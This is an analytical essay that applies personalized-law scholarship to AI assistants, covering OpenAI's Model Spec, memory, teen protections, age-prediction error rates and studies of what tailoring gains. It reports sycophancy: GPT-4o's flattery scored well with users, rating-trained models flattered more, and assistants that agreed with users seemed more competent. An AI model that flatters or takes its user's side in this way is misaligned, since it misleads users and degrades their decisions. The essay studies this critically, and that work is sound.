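ChatGPT's memory resembles a personalized default. A user's history can override guidelines, so someone who always asks for short answers may start getting them without asking. Porat and Strahilevitz would similarly have a court infer a dead person's wishes from their past conduct. Memory may matter more under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style, so that style can follow users' preferences more closely, and added a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations.

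Mistakes about style do much less harm than mistakes about inheritance, because the user can object in the next message. But a user may never notice that an answer is simpler because of something ChatGPT remembered, whereas people can look up a legal default before deciding whether to change it.

An operator can also limit what stored preferences do. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant receives a customer's saved preferences as quoted text, which has no authority of its own. The operator has told the model to use these preferences only for style. They include a thank-you at the end of every reply and any shipping discount the customer asks for. The model should say thank you but refuse a request for free shipping.

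Teen protections resemble a personalized mandate, since a fifteen-year-old can't waive them. For adults, they work more like a presumption. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would apply the under-18 experience when unsure of someone's age, and let adults verify theirs. Parents can also tailor some of a teenager's settings. The comparison with law is weakest on coverage, because a legal drinking age binds every bar in the area, while a teenager who dislikes ChatGPT's restrictions can try another company's chatbot.

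Like a medical license, verified access lets approved people do things that others may not. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders, who use the models to find and fix weaknesses in systems they have permission to test. A licensing board normally has to apply criteria set by law, and an applicant it rejects can usually appeal to a court. OpenAI, by contrast, decides which of its own customers to approve, and its approval applies only to its own models.

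Custom instructions, which users write once to apply to all their chats, are a form of self-personalization. Lawyers are interested in rules that people write for themselves, partly because such rules might help people resist later temptations. Custom instructions don't do this well if they have the same authority as the user's other messages, because a later message then overrides an earlier one. A student could write "never give me the full solution" in September and undo it in October by typing "just tell me". For the rule to bind the student, an operator would have to impose it, as with the algebra tutor.

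Operator instructions resemble a workplace's house rules, which apply to whoever is there, so they don't fit any of these categories well.

### Should private bodies make personalized law?

*Privatizing Personalized Law* (Verstein, 2019) uses "law" in a broad sense that includes a boss's orders to an employee and the terms that one party writes into a contract. House rules count as law in this sense. Verstein observes that scholars had mostly debated whether and how to personalize the law, and had paid little attention to who should write and enforce the personalized rules. Verstein argues that private bodies are often the best choice and that the state's own commands should play a smaller part. Many private bodies already make rules, including sports leagues, stock exchanges and diamond dealers' associations, which have their own tribunals.

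Verstein's main example is the futures exchange, where traders buy and sell contracts for later delivery of things such as cattle or government bonds. Exchanges limit how much each trader may hold so that nobody gains enough power to disrupt the market. In US Treasury bond futures, a trader who reached $1 billion had to stop buying until the exchange had asked about the position, the strategy behind it and any risks it was meant to offset. The exchange could then let the trader continue or order a reduction. The limit therefore depended on who was trading and why, up to $3 billion, which no trader could exceed.

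The Model Spec also combines fixed limits with variation inside them. But an exchange asks traders about their purpose, whereas the October 2025 Spec prohibits the model from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is probably sensible, since a chatbot usually can't check the answer, but it means an AI company may know a lot about a user's habits and very little about why they want a particular piece of information.

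In other respects, AI companies are well placed to personalize their rules. Verstein points out that lawmakers can personalize law only if they can obtain and process detailed information about people. OpenAI already has its users' conversations, while a legislature would have to collect such information. OpenAI can also correct its rules quickly, having published at least five versions of the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026. It has written tests to check whether its models comply.

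An AI company writes the rule, holds the data, applies the rule and profits from the result. The main concern with this arrangement is that the company may not suffer when the rule is bad. A futures exchange also does all of this, since it earns fees from the traders it regulates, but it has a good reason to prevent manipulation because manipulation drives traders away. An AI company can gain from a bad rule, at least for a while. GPT-4o's flattery did well on users' ratings, and a rule that let a lonely teenager talk to a chatbot all night might do well on measures of use.

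A root rule in OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue as a goal. For example, if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should mention that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them. However, OpenAI's own staff approve changes to the Spec, and OpenAI wrote the tests of compliance. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, but it could only advise.

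OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. Such competition can discourage a bad rule when users notice it, dislike it and can leave, but not when they enjoy it, as many people enjoy flattery. It also does little to protect outsiders, such as someone whose computer is broken into by a user who was badly vetted as a "defender".

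Users of an operator's product may be unable to leave it. OpenAI's promise about personalization covers only its own consumer products. OpenAI encourages operators to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. It notes that people can always use ChatGPT instead, but a student may have to use the homework app their school has chosen.

Verstein's discussion of equality gives another reason for caution. A firm that offers all its customers the same contract often writes terms to attract the well-informed ones, and the others benefit without reading anything. If the firm can vary the terms, it can give uninformed customers a worse deal. By the same logic, if everyone's ChatGPT has to meet one standard of objectivity, a careful user who complains about a slanted answer helps others who would have missed the slant. If each user had a separate standard, the complaint might help only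 the person who made it. Verstein adds that uniform terms don't always favor vulnerable people, who can end up subsidizing stronger ones.

Futures exchanges also don't tailor their rules alone. Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency, to set position limits too, and to make exceptions for businesses that are hedging genuine risks. A similar division of labor would suit AI. Companies and operators can reasonably be left to write the rules on tone, format and subject matter, where they have the relevant information and mistakes usually do little harm. The case for leaving teen protections and verified access entirely to the company is much weaker, because its interests can diverge from those of the people the rules protect. An outside body should at least set minimum rules in those areas and check how the company applies them.

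## How much accuracy tailoring gains, and who receives it

A tailored rule, whether a legislature or an AI company writes it, has to do better than a good uniform rule by enough to justify the tailoring. Ben-Shahar and Porat, in the University of Chicago Law School's article on their book, compare uniform laws to shoes made in a single size. On this analogy, the gain from tailoring depends on how much people differ and how well the rule-maker measures those differences. Ben-Shahar also calculates that if 40,000 people die on the roads each year, data-driven traffic rules that cut deaths by 30% would save 12,000 lives. The 30% is a supposition, and the size of the benefit depends on it.

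### A formula for the gain

Suppose each person has an ideal rule, the one that would best serve the law's goal in their case, such as the number of days they should have to cancel a loan. Suppose also that the harm from a wrong rule is proportional to the square of its distance from the ideal, so an error of four days does four times as much harm as an error of two. The variance of the ideal rules, V, is their average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how much people's ideal rules differ.

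The best uniform rule is the mean, which gives an average loss of V. Any other uniform rule gives an average loss of V plus its squared distance from the mean.

If lawmakers know some facts about each person, they can give everyone the average ideal rule of the people who share those facts. When the facts explain a share R² of the variance, the average cost falls to (1 − R²)V. The accuracy gain is the difference between the two costs, R²V, and tailoring pays when

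R²V > C

where C is the cost per person of gathering the data, running the system and handling complaints.

In a hypothetical example, four equally large groups of borrowers have ideal cancellation periods of two, four, eight and ten days. The mean is six days, and the squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so their average, V, is 10. Each squared day of error costs $1, and tailoring costs $2 per borrower. The best uniform law, a six-day period for everyone, therefore costs $10 per borrower.

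Now suppose that the two groups with short ideal periods are experienced borrowers and the other two are first-time borrowers. A law that distinguishes them would give experienced borrowers three days and first-time borrowers nine. Everyone's period would be one day from their ideal, at a cost of $1. R² is 0.9, the gain is $9, and $7 of it remains after the cost of tailoring.

The case for tailoring weakens quickly if lawmakers have to guess who is experienced, perhaps from age and address. If those guesses are unreliable, it is best to move both periods back towards six days. The table assumes that wrong guesses are equally common in every group.

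| Borrowers misjudged | Best periods (days) | R² | Cost per borrower | Gain over uniform law | Cost if the law trusts every guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 and 9 | 0.90 | $1.00 | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| 10% | 3.6 and 8.4 | 0.58 | $4.24 | $5.76 | $4.60 |
| 25% | 4.5 and 7.5 | 0.23 | $7.75 | $2.25 | $10.00 |
| 40% | 5.4 and 6.6 | 0.04 | $9.64 | $0.36 | $15.40 |

If a quarter of the guesses are wrong, the gain barely covers the $2 per borrower that lawmakers would pay for tailoring. If 40% are wrong, the gain falls to 36 cents per borrower.

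The last column shows the results if the law gives three or nine days regardless of how reliable the guesses are. At a 25% error rate the whole gain disappears, and at 40% borrowers are much worse off than under a uniform rule. Most of this loss comes from a few large errors. A borrower who needs ten days and gets three bears a cost of $49, compared with $16 under the uniform law. A careful lawmaker with a weak predictor would therefore write rules that hardly vary between borrowers, and might reasonably question whether the system needs the data.

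Lawmakers should also compare tailoring with the best uniform rule, which may not be the one in force. If the law now gives everyone three days, the average cost is $19, which is the variance of 10 plus 9, the square of the three-day gap between the rule and the six-day mean. Perfect sorting would reduce the cost to $1, but changing the uniform period to six days would achieve half of that $18 saving without any personal data.

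Assuming that harm grows with the square of the error is convenient, but errors in one direction are often worse. A borrower with too few days may be stuck with a ruinous loan, while a few extra days cause the lender only some uncertainty. In that case, both uniform and tailored periods should be somewhat longer than the averages suggest. R² measures accuracy only across the whole population, so it doesn't capture the shifts in individual predictions described in *Unstable Personalized Law*.

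### Two consumers under four legal regimes

The formula treats everyone's errors alike and ignores who pays for a rule. Ben-Shahar and Porat give a small example that accounts for both. Consumers of two types, A and B, can each buy one unit of a product, and the law decides how much protection comes with it, such as a right to return the product for a refund. The table shows, in dollars, what the protection is worth to each type and what it costs the seller to provide.

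| Protection | Value to A | Cost of protecting A | Value to B | Cost of protecting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 12 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Type A values protection more than Type B does at either level, but is much more expensive to protect, perhaps because A buys rashly and returns more goods. Each buyer also gets $1 of benefit from the product itself, whatever the level of protection. The two types are equally common, and buyers know what protection is worth to them. Competition keeps the price of protection equal to its cost, and people buy only if they expect to benefit. For now, the example assumes that buyers can't resell to each other or pass as the other type.

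If the law must give everyone the same protection at the same price, the low level is best. It costs the seller $6 on average, so both types pay $6. A gets $8 of value from the protection and $1 from use, so A ends up $3 ahead, while B ends up $1 ahead.

If protection stays uniform but sellers may charge each type its own cost, A would have to pay $10 for benefits worth $9, so A doesn't buy. B pays $2 and ends up $5 ahead. Lawmakers who foresaw that A wouldn't buy could choose high protection instead, which would leave B $7 ahead.

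A third possibility is personalized protection at a uniform price. The law gives each type the level of protection whose value most exceeds its cost, which is none for A and high for B. The average cost is $2, so A would pay $2 for no protection and get only $1 of value from the product. A therefore leaves the market, the price rises to $4, and B ends up $7 ahead.

When both protection and price are personalized, A gets no protection and pays nothing for it, so A keeps the $1 gained from using the product. B pays $4 for high protection and again ends up $7 ahead.

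| Regime | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform protection, uniform price | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| Uniform protection (low), personalized price | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Personalized protection, uniform price | $0 | $7 | $7 |
| Personalized protection, personalized price | $1 | $7 | $8 |

Full personalization doubles the total, and B receives more than the whole increase. A values protection most but gets none, and falls from $3 to $1, the same amount A would have if the law protected no one. B could pay A $2 to make up the loss and still be $4 better off than under the uniform law, but the regime doesn't require it.

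Tailoring the law accounts for only $1 of the example's rise from $4 to $8, because high protection for everyone at personalized prices already produces $7. Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that a well-functioning market with informed buyers would reach the $8 outcome without a legal mandate. Personalized protection is therefore most useful where buyers are not informed. But lawmakers would have to estimate what a protection is worth to people who don't know it themselves, and those estimates would contain the errors included in the formula.

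### When tailoring hurts the people a law is meant to protect

Under the uniform law, A pays $6 for protection that costs $10, and B pays the other $4. Ben-Shahar and Porat call this a cross-subsidy and judge it by who A and B are. If, for example, type A buyers are less educated and often regret their purchases, the subsidy helps the people the law was meant to help, unless it grows so large that B stops buying. The price would then rise to $10, and A would stop buying too.

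Type A might instead be sophisticated shoppers who know how to get the most out of a returns policy, in which case less sophisticated shoppers are paying for them. Ben-Shahar seems to have this possibility in mind when he tells the University of Chicago Law School that educated and affluent people benefit disproportionately from protections meant for the weak. For example, a seller's duty to compensate injured customers is worth more to high earners, because they lose more income if an accident leaves them unable to work. If everyone pays the same price for the product, low earners subsidize high earners, and tailoring would end this subsidy.

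Porat argues in the Tel Aviv University law review that the law can protect a weak group without a cross-subsidy through uniform rules. In Porat's view, it is more direct and more just to separate people who need protection from those who don't and give each person what suits them. A law meant to protect irrational or poorly informed people would then protect only them.

This works if the tailored rule follows need. In the two-consumer example, the rule follows need minus cost, and A's need is expensive to meet. A lawmaker could not both follow Porat's advice and maximize total surplus. The longer cancellation periods that Ben-Shahar wants for poorer and less educated borrowers raise the same problem, because those borrowers may cancel more often and cost lenders more.

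Ben-Shahar and Porat mostly blame personalized prices when weak consumers lose out. They say tailored protection doesn't necessarily hurt the weakest as long as prices are uniform. But in their own example, tailored protection at a uniform price takes A from $3 to nothing, which is worse for A than full personalization. They do recognize the danger for disadvantaged groups that value protection highly but are disproportionately expensive to protect.

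A milder kind of tailoring would treat A better. Suppose that the law gave A low protection and B high protection, and required a single price. The average cost would be $7. A would end up $2 ahead and B $4 ahead, for a total of $6. Both types would stay in the market, and B would still get more protection than under the uniform law. Lawmakers would thus have three serious options:

| Protection and price | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
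|---|---|---|---|
| Low for both, one price | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| Low for A, high for B, one price | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| None for A, high for B, separate prices | $1 | $7 | $8 |

Someone who wanted the largest total would pick the last option. Someone who cared most about Type A would pick the uniform law, and someone who wanted the worst-off buyer to do as well as possible would pick the middle option. All three know the same facts about A and B, so better data would not settle their disagreement.

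### Eidenmueller's objection

Ben-Shahar and Porat recommend personalized law for its "precision benefit", meaning that tailored rules would better achieve whatever goals the law has. Eidenmueller calls this benefit a distraction because it leaves open what those goals are. He attributes the close fit between personalized law and welfarism to normative individualism, the idea that judgments about what is good for society must start from individuals. But he considers welfarism, including the utilitarian aim of maximizing total welfare, highly problematic, so he would give personalized law only a limited role. He expects that a state that pursued personalized law without compromise would become a "totalitarian dystopia".

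A few months later, without mentioning Eidenmueller, Ben-Shahar stood by the claim that personalized law can serve any goal. Punitive laws, for example, could reflect how culpable each wrongdoer is, given their individual circumstances. This example matters because many people who care about culpability are not utilitarians. Ben-Shahar and Porat have also argued that tailored consumer protections can serve dignity and justice as well as efficiency.

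The formula for the accuracy gain supports part of this answer. It requires an ideal rule for each person, which could come from either a theory of desert or a theory of welfare. Under a theory of desert, the ideal criminal sentence would be the one the offender deserves, and a court that knew more about the offender might get closer to it.

Eidenmueller's objection is stronger against the next step, in which the formula averages the errors. If tailoring brings a thousand sentences slightly closer to what the offenders deserve but makes one far too harsh, the average error can fall. A utilitarian may accept that exchange, but someone who believes each offender has a right not to suffer more than they deserve has a reason to reject it.

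Averaging also requires deciding whose gains count for more. Moving from the uniform law to full personalization costs A $2 and gives B $6, so it is an improvement only if a dollar to A matters less than three times as much as a dollar to B, which is debatable if A is poor and B is rich. The dollar values may also understate a poor buyer's need, because they partly reflect what people can afford.

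Ben-Shahar and Porat could reply that uniform laws involve these choices too. A legislature that requires low protection for everyone has favored A over B, perhaps without noticing. This is a fair defense of tailoring as an option, but they could no longer claim that precision alone can justify it, because lawmakers need to decide how to treat A and B before they can say which rule is more precise.

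Eidenmueller argues that states should concentrate on controlling "wild personalization" by powerful private actors. Personalization by AI assistants fits that description fairly well, and researchers have begun to measure what users gain from it.

### How much better a tailored AI model does

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared tailored and untailored models with the people whose preferences the tailoring was supposed to fit. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbots' answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. All four came from Meta's Llama family:

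- a generic model
- the generic model with further training on everyone's pooled ratings
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a separate profile for each person
- a model whose instructions contained a description of the person, drawn either from demographic facts alone or from a fuller summary of their preferences

Participants rated their conversations from 0 to 100. Compared with the generic model, the pooled model scored 4.33 points higher and the individually tailored model 5.78 points higher. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from training that treats every user alike, and individual tailoring added only about 1.5 points. A better uniform rule also produced most of the benefit for the cancellation period.

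Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how much they would hypothetically pay for each model. Compared with the generic model, participants bid 33 cents a week more for the pooled model and 43 cents more for the individually tailored one. By these bids, a company could spend about 10 cents per user per week on individual tailoring, beyond what it spent on the pooled model, before the extra cost exceeded what users thought it was worth. That 10-cent difference was only borderline statistically significant.

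The model with a written description of the user scored 3.61 points below the generic model. Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the personalized model's shorter answers, so the result may be better evidence about that method than about the value of knowing the user. Most commercial assistants personalize by putting user information into the instructions, but their models are much stronger and might use it better.

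The same experiment gives some idea of how predictable individual preferences are. Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, play each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. When it saw the participant's four conversations, it picked their favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, so some of the variation in their stated preferences is noise that no amount of data about them could predict.

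Ratings of this kind mix many qualities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked at one quality, whether a model's advice gives weight to the values that matter most to the user. They used a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about 19 values, such as achievement, tolerance and power. From 959 Americans who had answered it, they chose 152 with very different profiles. They also had an AI model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. For example, a question about a job offer might set ambition against family duty.

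Poole and Jahanbakhsh then had a small Llama model answer requests they had kept out of its training. A second model scored the values each answer expressed. In the table, a match of 1 means the answer's ranking of the relevant values was identical to the user's, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. A third model graded the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the model had to work with | Match with the user's values | Logic |
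|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the values relevant to the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, plus training to express them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts made almost no difference, and the result was similar with a larger model from Google. The model may have missed some of the useful information in those facts, but weak predictors behave this way in practice. A lawmaker or company that tailored advice by age and sex would take on the drawbacks of sorting people and gain very little accuracy.

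The model matched users more closely when it received only the few values relevant to the question than when it received the whole profile. A system that collects everything about its users may do worse than one that asks them a few well-chosen questions.

People noticed less improvement than the automatic scores suggest. Fifty-one participants read untailored answers and answers written with the relevant values. They rated the targeted values 4.62 out of 6 in the tailored answers and 4.44 in the untailored ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

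The AI grader's logic scores fell as the tailoring became stronger, from 4.00 to 3.41 for the best-matching method. In a separate check, human readers' scores fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the AI grader's lower scores partly reflect a bias against certain values. Even so, the human scores suggest some loss of quality.

Tailoring improved the advice for users who cared most about power, status and achievement, but under every method the advice fitted them less well than it fitted other users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the underlying model tends to give caring and cautious answers, so training has to work against that tendency for these users.

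Many requests leave little room for this kind of tailoring. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages sent to a chatbot and found a conflict of values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. V in the formula may be close to zero for much of what people ask, because the same answer would suit nearly everyone.

### What users like and what is good for them

Advice can match a person's values more closely without being better advice. A user who cares most about status may get an answer that favors status, take a job for its title and regret it. High ratings don't guarantee good advice either, as OpenAI found when training led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

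Flattery rose in the PRISM-X experiment too. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score the answers from 1 to 10 for several traits, including sycophancy, which covers flattery and undue agreement. The two models trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the two that weren't. They also scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes presenting themselves as a friend and claiming shared experiences. But their answers were also more specific, by 0.46 points.

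Participants rewarded all three traits. Among answers of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Multiplying that by the 0.50-point rise in sycophancy gives about one rating point, or roughly a fifth of what the trained models gained over the generic one. This estimate is rough because the sycophancy may not have caused the higher ratings. By the same calculation, greater specificity accounts for about twice as much, so users were also rewarding something useful. Because the comparison combines the pooled and individually tailored models, it doesn't show whether tailoring to individuals increases sycophancy more than ordinary training on ratings does.

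Agreement affects how competent an assistant seems. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They randomly assigned the assistant a side to take and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants rated it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. The underlying model was always the same, so the higher competence ratings don't show that the assistant was more capable when it agreed. An assistant that learned to take its user's side could become more popular without giving better answers.

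Matching the assistant's personality to the user's didn't have this effect. Introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and less competent. Eder and colleagues therefore suggest that much of people's satisfaction with personalized AI may come from hearing their own opinions.

A few minutes of conversation can't reveal whether people become dependent on a tailored assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group had an untailored chatbot, another had one that received summaries of their previous conversations, and a third had one that received a profile from a long questionnaire. Participants rated both tailored chatbots as much more personalized than the untailored one, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. The other effects below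 are also in standard deviations.

Tailoring did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in how much people regretted sharing information or how intimate they said their conversations were.

In the test of over-reliance, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object after participants had learned that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Both tailored groups accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the untailored group (differences of 0.05 and 0.07). People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (a difference of 0.17). The number of personal details they revealed also grew faster over the five days, although they didn't report sharing more. Those last two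 results come from exploratory analyses that were not corrected for the number of tests, so they may be due to chance.

Contrary to the usual fears, both tailored groups were less willing than the untailored group to take the chatbot's advice after the first day, by 0.35 and 0.41. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information about people to use yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put them off. The gap narrowed over the week. By the end, the untailored and memory groups had become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The questionnaire group had not, and was 0.29 more comfortable asking experts than the untailored group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

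These results make a strong, rapid effect of tailoring on dependence unlikely, at least for relationship advice. They don't exclude a weaker or slower effect, because Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 0.30, and a habit can take more than five days to form. A smaller effect could still matter across the hundreds of millions of people who use personalized AI.

Evidence on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive is mixed. Eder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 became significantly more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Akbulut and colleagues describe another experiment on political issues, in which personalizing the arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's training or rhetorical strategy. Any gain in persuasion could help a user who wants to stop smoking or a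 company that wants to sell that user something.

Few studies measure whether tailoring improves people's lives. Akbulut and colleagues summarize an earlier randomized trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, in which access to previous chats had no effect on participants' social and emotional health, though it made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but that it doesn't improve their well-being. The experiments so far provide modest evidence that tailoring increases approval, but almost no evidence that it makes people better off.

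Most of this evidence concerns tastes, opinions and values, where tailoring may have the least to offer. Facts about a person's situation could matter more, but none of these experiments tests tailoring to such facts. For example, someone with liver disease may need a lower limit on acetaminophen than other adults, and a model that knows about the disease can give a safer answer whether or not the user likes it. In the formula, the disease would have a high R² because it directly changes the right answer, and a mistake could do far more harm than an answer in the wrong tone. Knowing that single fact might therefore help the user more than a detailed profile of their personality.

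## What the system must know about a person: age prediction and privacy

In their book, Ben-Shahar and Porat distinguish two roles that age can play in a personalized rule. Age is an input when the law uses it to set something else, such as how fast a sixty-five-year-old may drive. It is an output when the law sets a personal minimum age for driving or buying alcohol, so that a careful seventeen-year-old might qualify before a reckless twenty-year-old.

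A personal age limit requires much more data than a uniform one. A bar that enforces a drinking age of twenty-one needs only a date of birth. If each person had their own drinking age, the bar would still have to check the date of birth, and the state would also have to predict how each person behaves when drunk, perhaps from accidents, school records and purchases.

ChatGPT uses age as an input, but only distinguishes users under 18 from adults. Common Sense Media, an American watchdog group, tested the product for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and found no meaningful difference in how it treated thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds. OpenAI could instead make age an output by giving each user the adult version once they seemed mature enough. Some seventeen-year-olds would benefit. This would be more accurate than a fixed line at 18, but much more intrusive, because OpenAI would have to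 judge every teenager's maturity from their conversations.

### Asking, inferring and verifying

A company can ask for a user's age, infer it from behavior or verify it with evidence. Asking reveals the least, and users know exactly what they have disclosed, but it works only if they tell the truth. Inference takes no effort from the user and can catch false answers, but it will be wrong about some people, who may not know that the company has guessed their age. Verification is usually the most reliable method and the most burdensome for honest people, who must provide a photograph or an official document even though they told the truth.

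OpenAI uses all three. New users state their age when they sign up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that then estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists the general topics the user talks about. Neither source gives the weight of each signal. Asking about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon would presumably make a user look young, but the user might be a parent helping with homework.

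The estimate can override a stated date of birth. A user who registered as a twenty-five-year-old may learn by email that the account has moved into ChatGPT for Teens. The user can keep using it with teen protections without verifying anything. An adult who wants the full version back can appeal through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government identity document. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes whatever the user submits within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age and stops running age prediction on that account.

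A face doesn't show a date of birth, so when Persona relies on a selfie alone, the appeal replaces an age estimate based on behavior with one based on appearance.

Appeals are also likely to correct the mistake of putting an adult in teen mode much more often than the mistake of giving a teenager the adult version. The adult will notice the restrictions and may want to remove them, while the teenager has little reason to complain. A parent who discovers the mistake can't correct it alone because, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the age check.

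OpenAI uses the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age, partly in response to this. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) adds that people who use ChatGPT without logging in also get a more protective version. In January 2026 OpenAI expected to bring age prediction to the European Union within weeks, but in May the blueprint still described it as coming soon.

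OpenAI based the Under-18 Principles on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage them to seek support from people offline, to treat them without condescension but not as adults, and to set clear expectations. Subjects that call for extra care include dangerous substances, self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. OpenAI tightened the principles for the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The model must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that it shouldn't call itself a friend either.

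Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, instructions and features within ChatGPT. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. They can also receive alerts if the child seems to be at serious risk.

### How often age prediction might be wrong

OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect", but neither it nor the January announcement gives an error rate. OpenAI has started to include under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. These measure how well a model handles sensitive requests from teenagers, not how often ChatGPT recognizes a teenager. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers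 who are logged out or have given a false age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system put some adults in teen mode, but we can't tell from complaints how common the mistake is.

An age-prediction system needs two error rates, one for minors and one for adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90 of them as minors, along with 45 of the 900 adults. It misses 10% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. A third of the 135 flagged accounts belong to adults, even though the system is right about 95% of adults.

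Adults make up a larger share of the accounts that age prediction flags when more minors give their true age at sign-up, if the system's accuracy stays the same. Suppose 60 of the 100 minors give their true age, leaving 40 for the system to find. It flags 36 of them, along with the same 45 adults, so more than half of the people it moves into teen mode are adults.

OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. The middle row of this table shows a hypothetical, more cautious setting that flags 97 minors and 15% of adults. The last row shows what would happen if OpenAI treated everyone as a minor until they verified their age, and the check never failed.

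| Policy | Minors missed | Adults who must prove their age to get the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 10 | 45 |
| More cautious setting | 3 | 135 |
| Verification for everyone | 0 | 900 |

The cautious setting protects seven more minors and restricts 90 more adults, so it is worth choosing if missing a minor does at least thirteen times as much harm as wrongly restricting an adult. That seems plausible for conversations about suicide, but much less so for ones about gory films. OpenAI could restrict the most dangerous subjects on weak evidence that a user is a minor, and milder ones only on strong evidence.

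OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. At the rates in the original example, age prediction would put 45 million adults in teen mode and leave 10 million minors out of it for every billion users.

### When ChatGPT fails to recognize a teenager

Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Most of the accounts were registered with an age under 18, so these tests show how ChatGPT responds when the account already identifies the user as a teenager. The group tested age prediction separately, using several accounts it had registered to nineteen-year-olds.

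Over seven days, testers used those accounts to send roughly 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. None of the accounts switched to teen mode. The testers then said explicitly that they were 13. The model's replies reflected this, and one began "At 13", but the accounts stayed in the adult version and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, emphasizes that this failure occurs before the teen protections can take effect.

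The test is too small to provide an error rate. OpenAI's system uses patterns that may take longer than a week to emerge, and adults posing as thirteen-year-olds may not behave like real ones. The result is more damaging where testers stated their age, because the system did not have to infer it from subtle signs. The model that wrote the replies used the stated age, but whatever decides which version an account gets did not act on it.

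OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to reclassify an account because of one sentence about the user's age, which could be a joke or a line from a story. But if the user made such statements repeatedly, ChatGPT could ask them to confirm their age. This would take an adult a few seconds and require no new data about anyone else.

Replies that tell a child what is normal "at 13" could also mislead parents into assuming that ChatGPT's teen protections are on.

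### When teen mode is on

Common Sense Media ran its main tests twice, from July 13 to August 17 and from August 25 to September 28, using the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts included each kind of help on accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds.

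| The answer... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| offered any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
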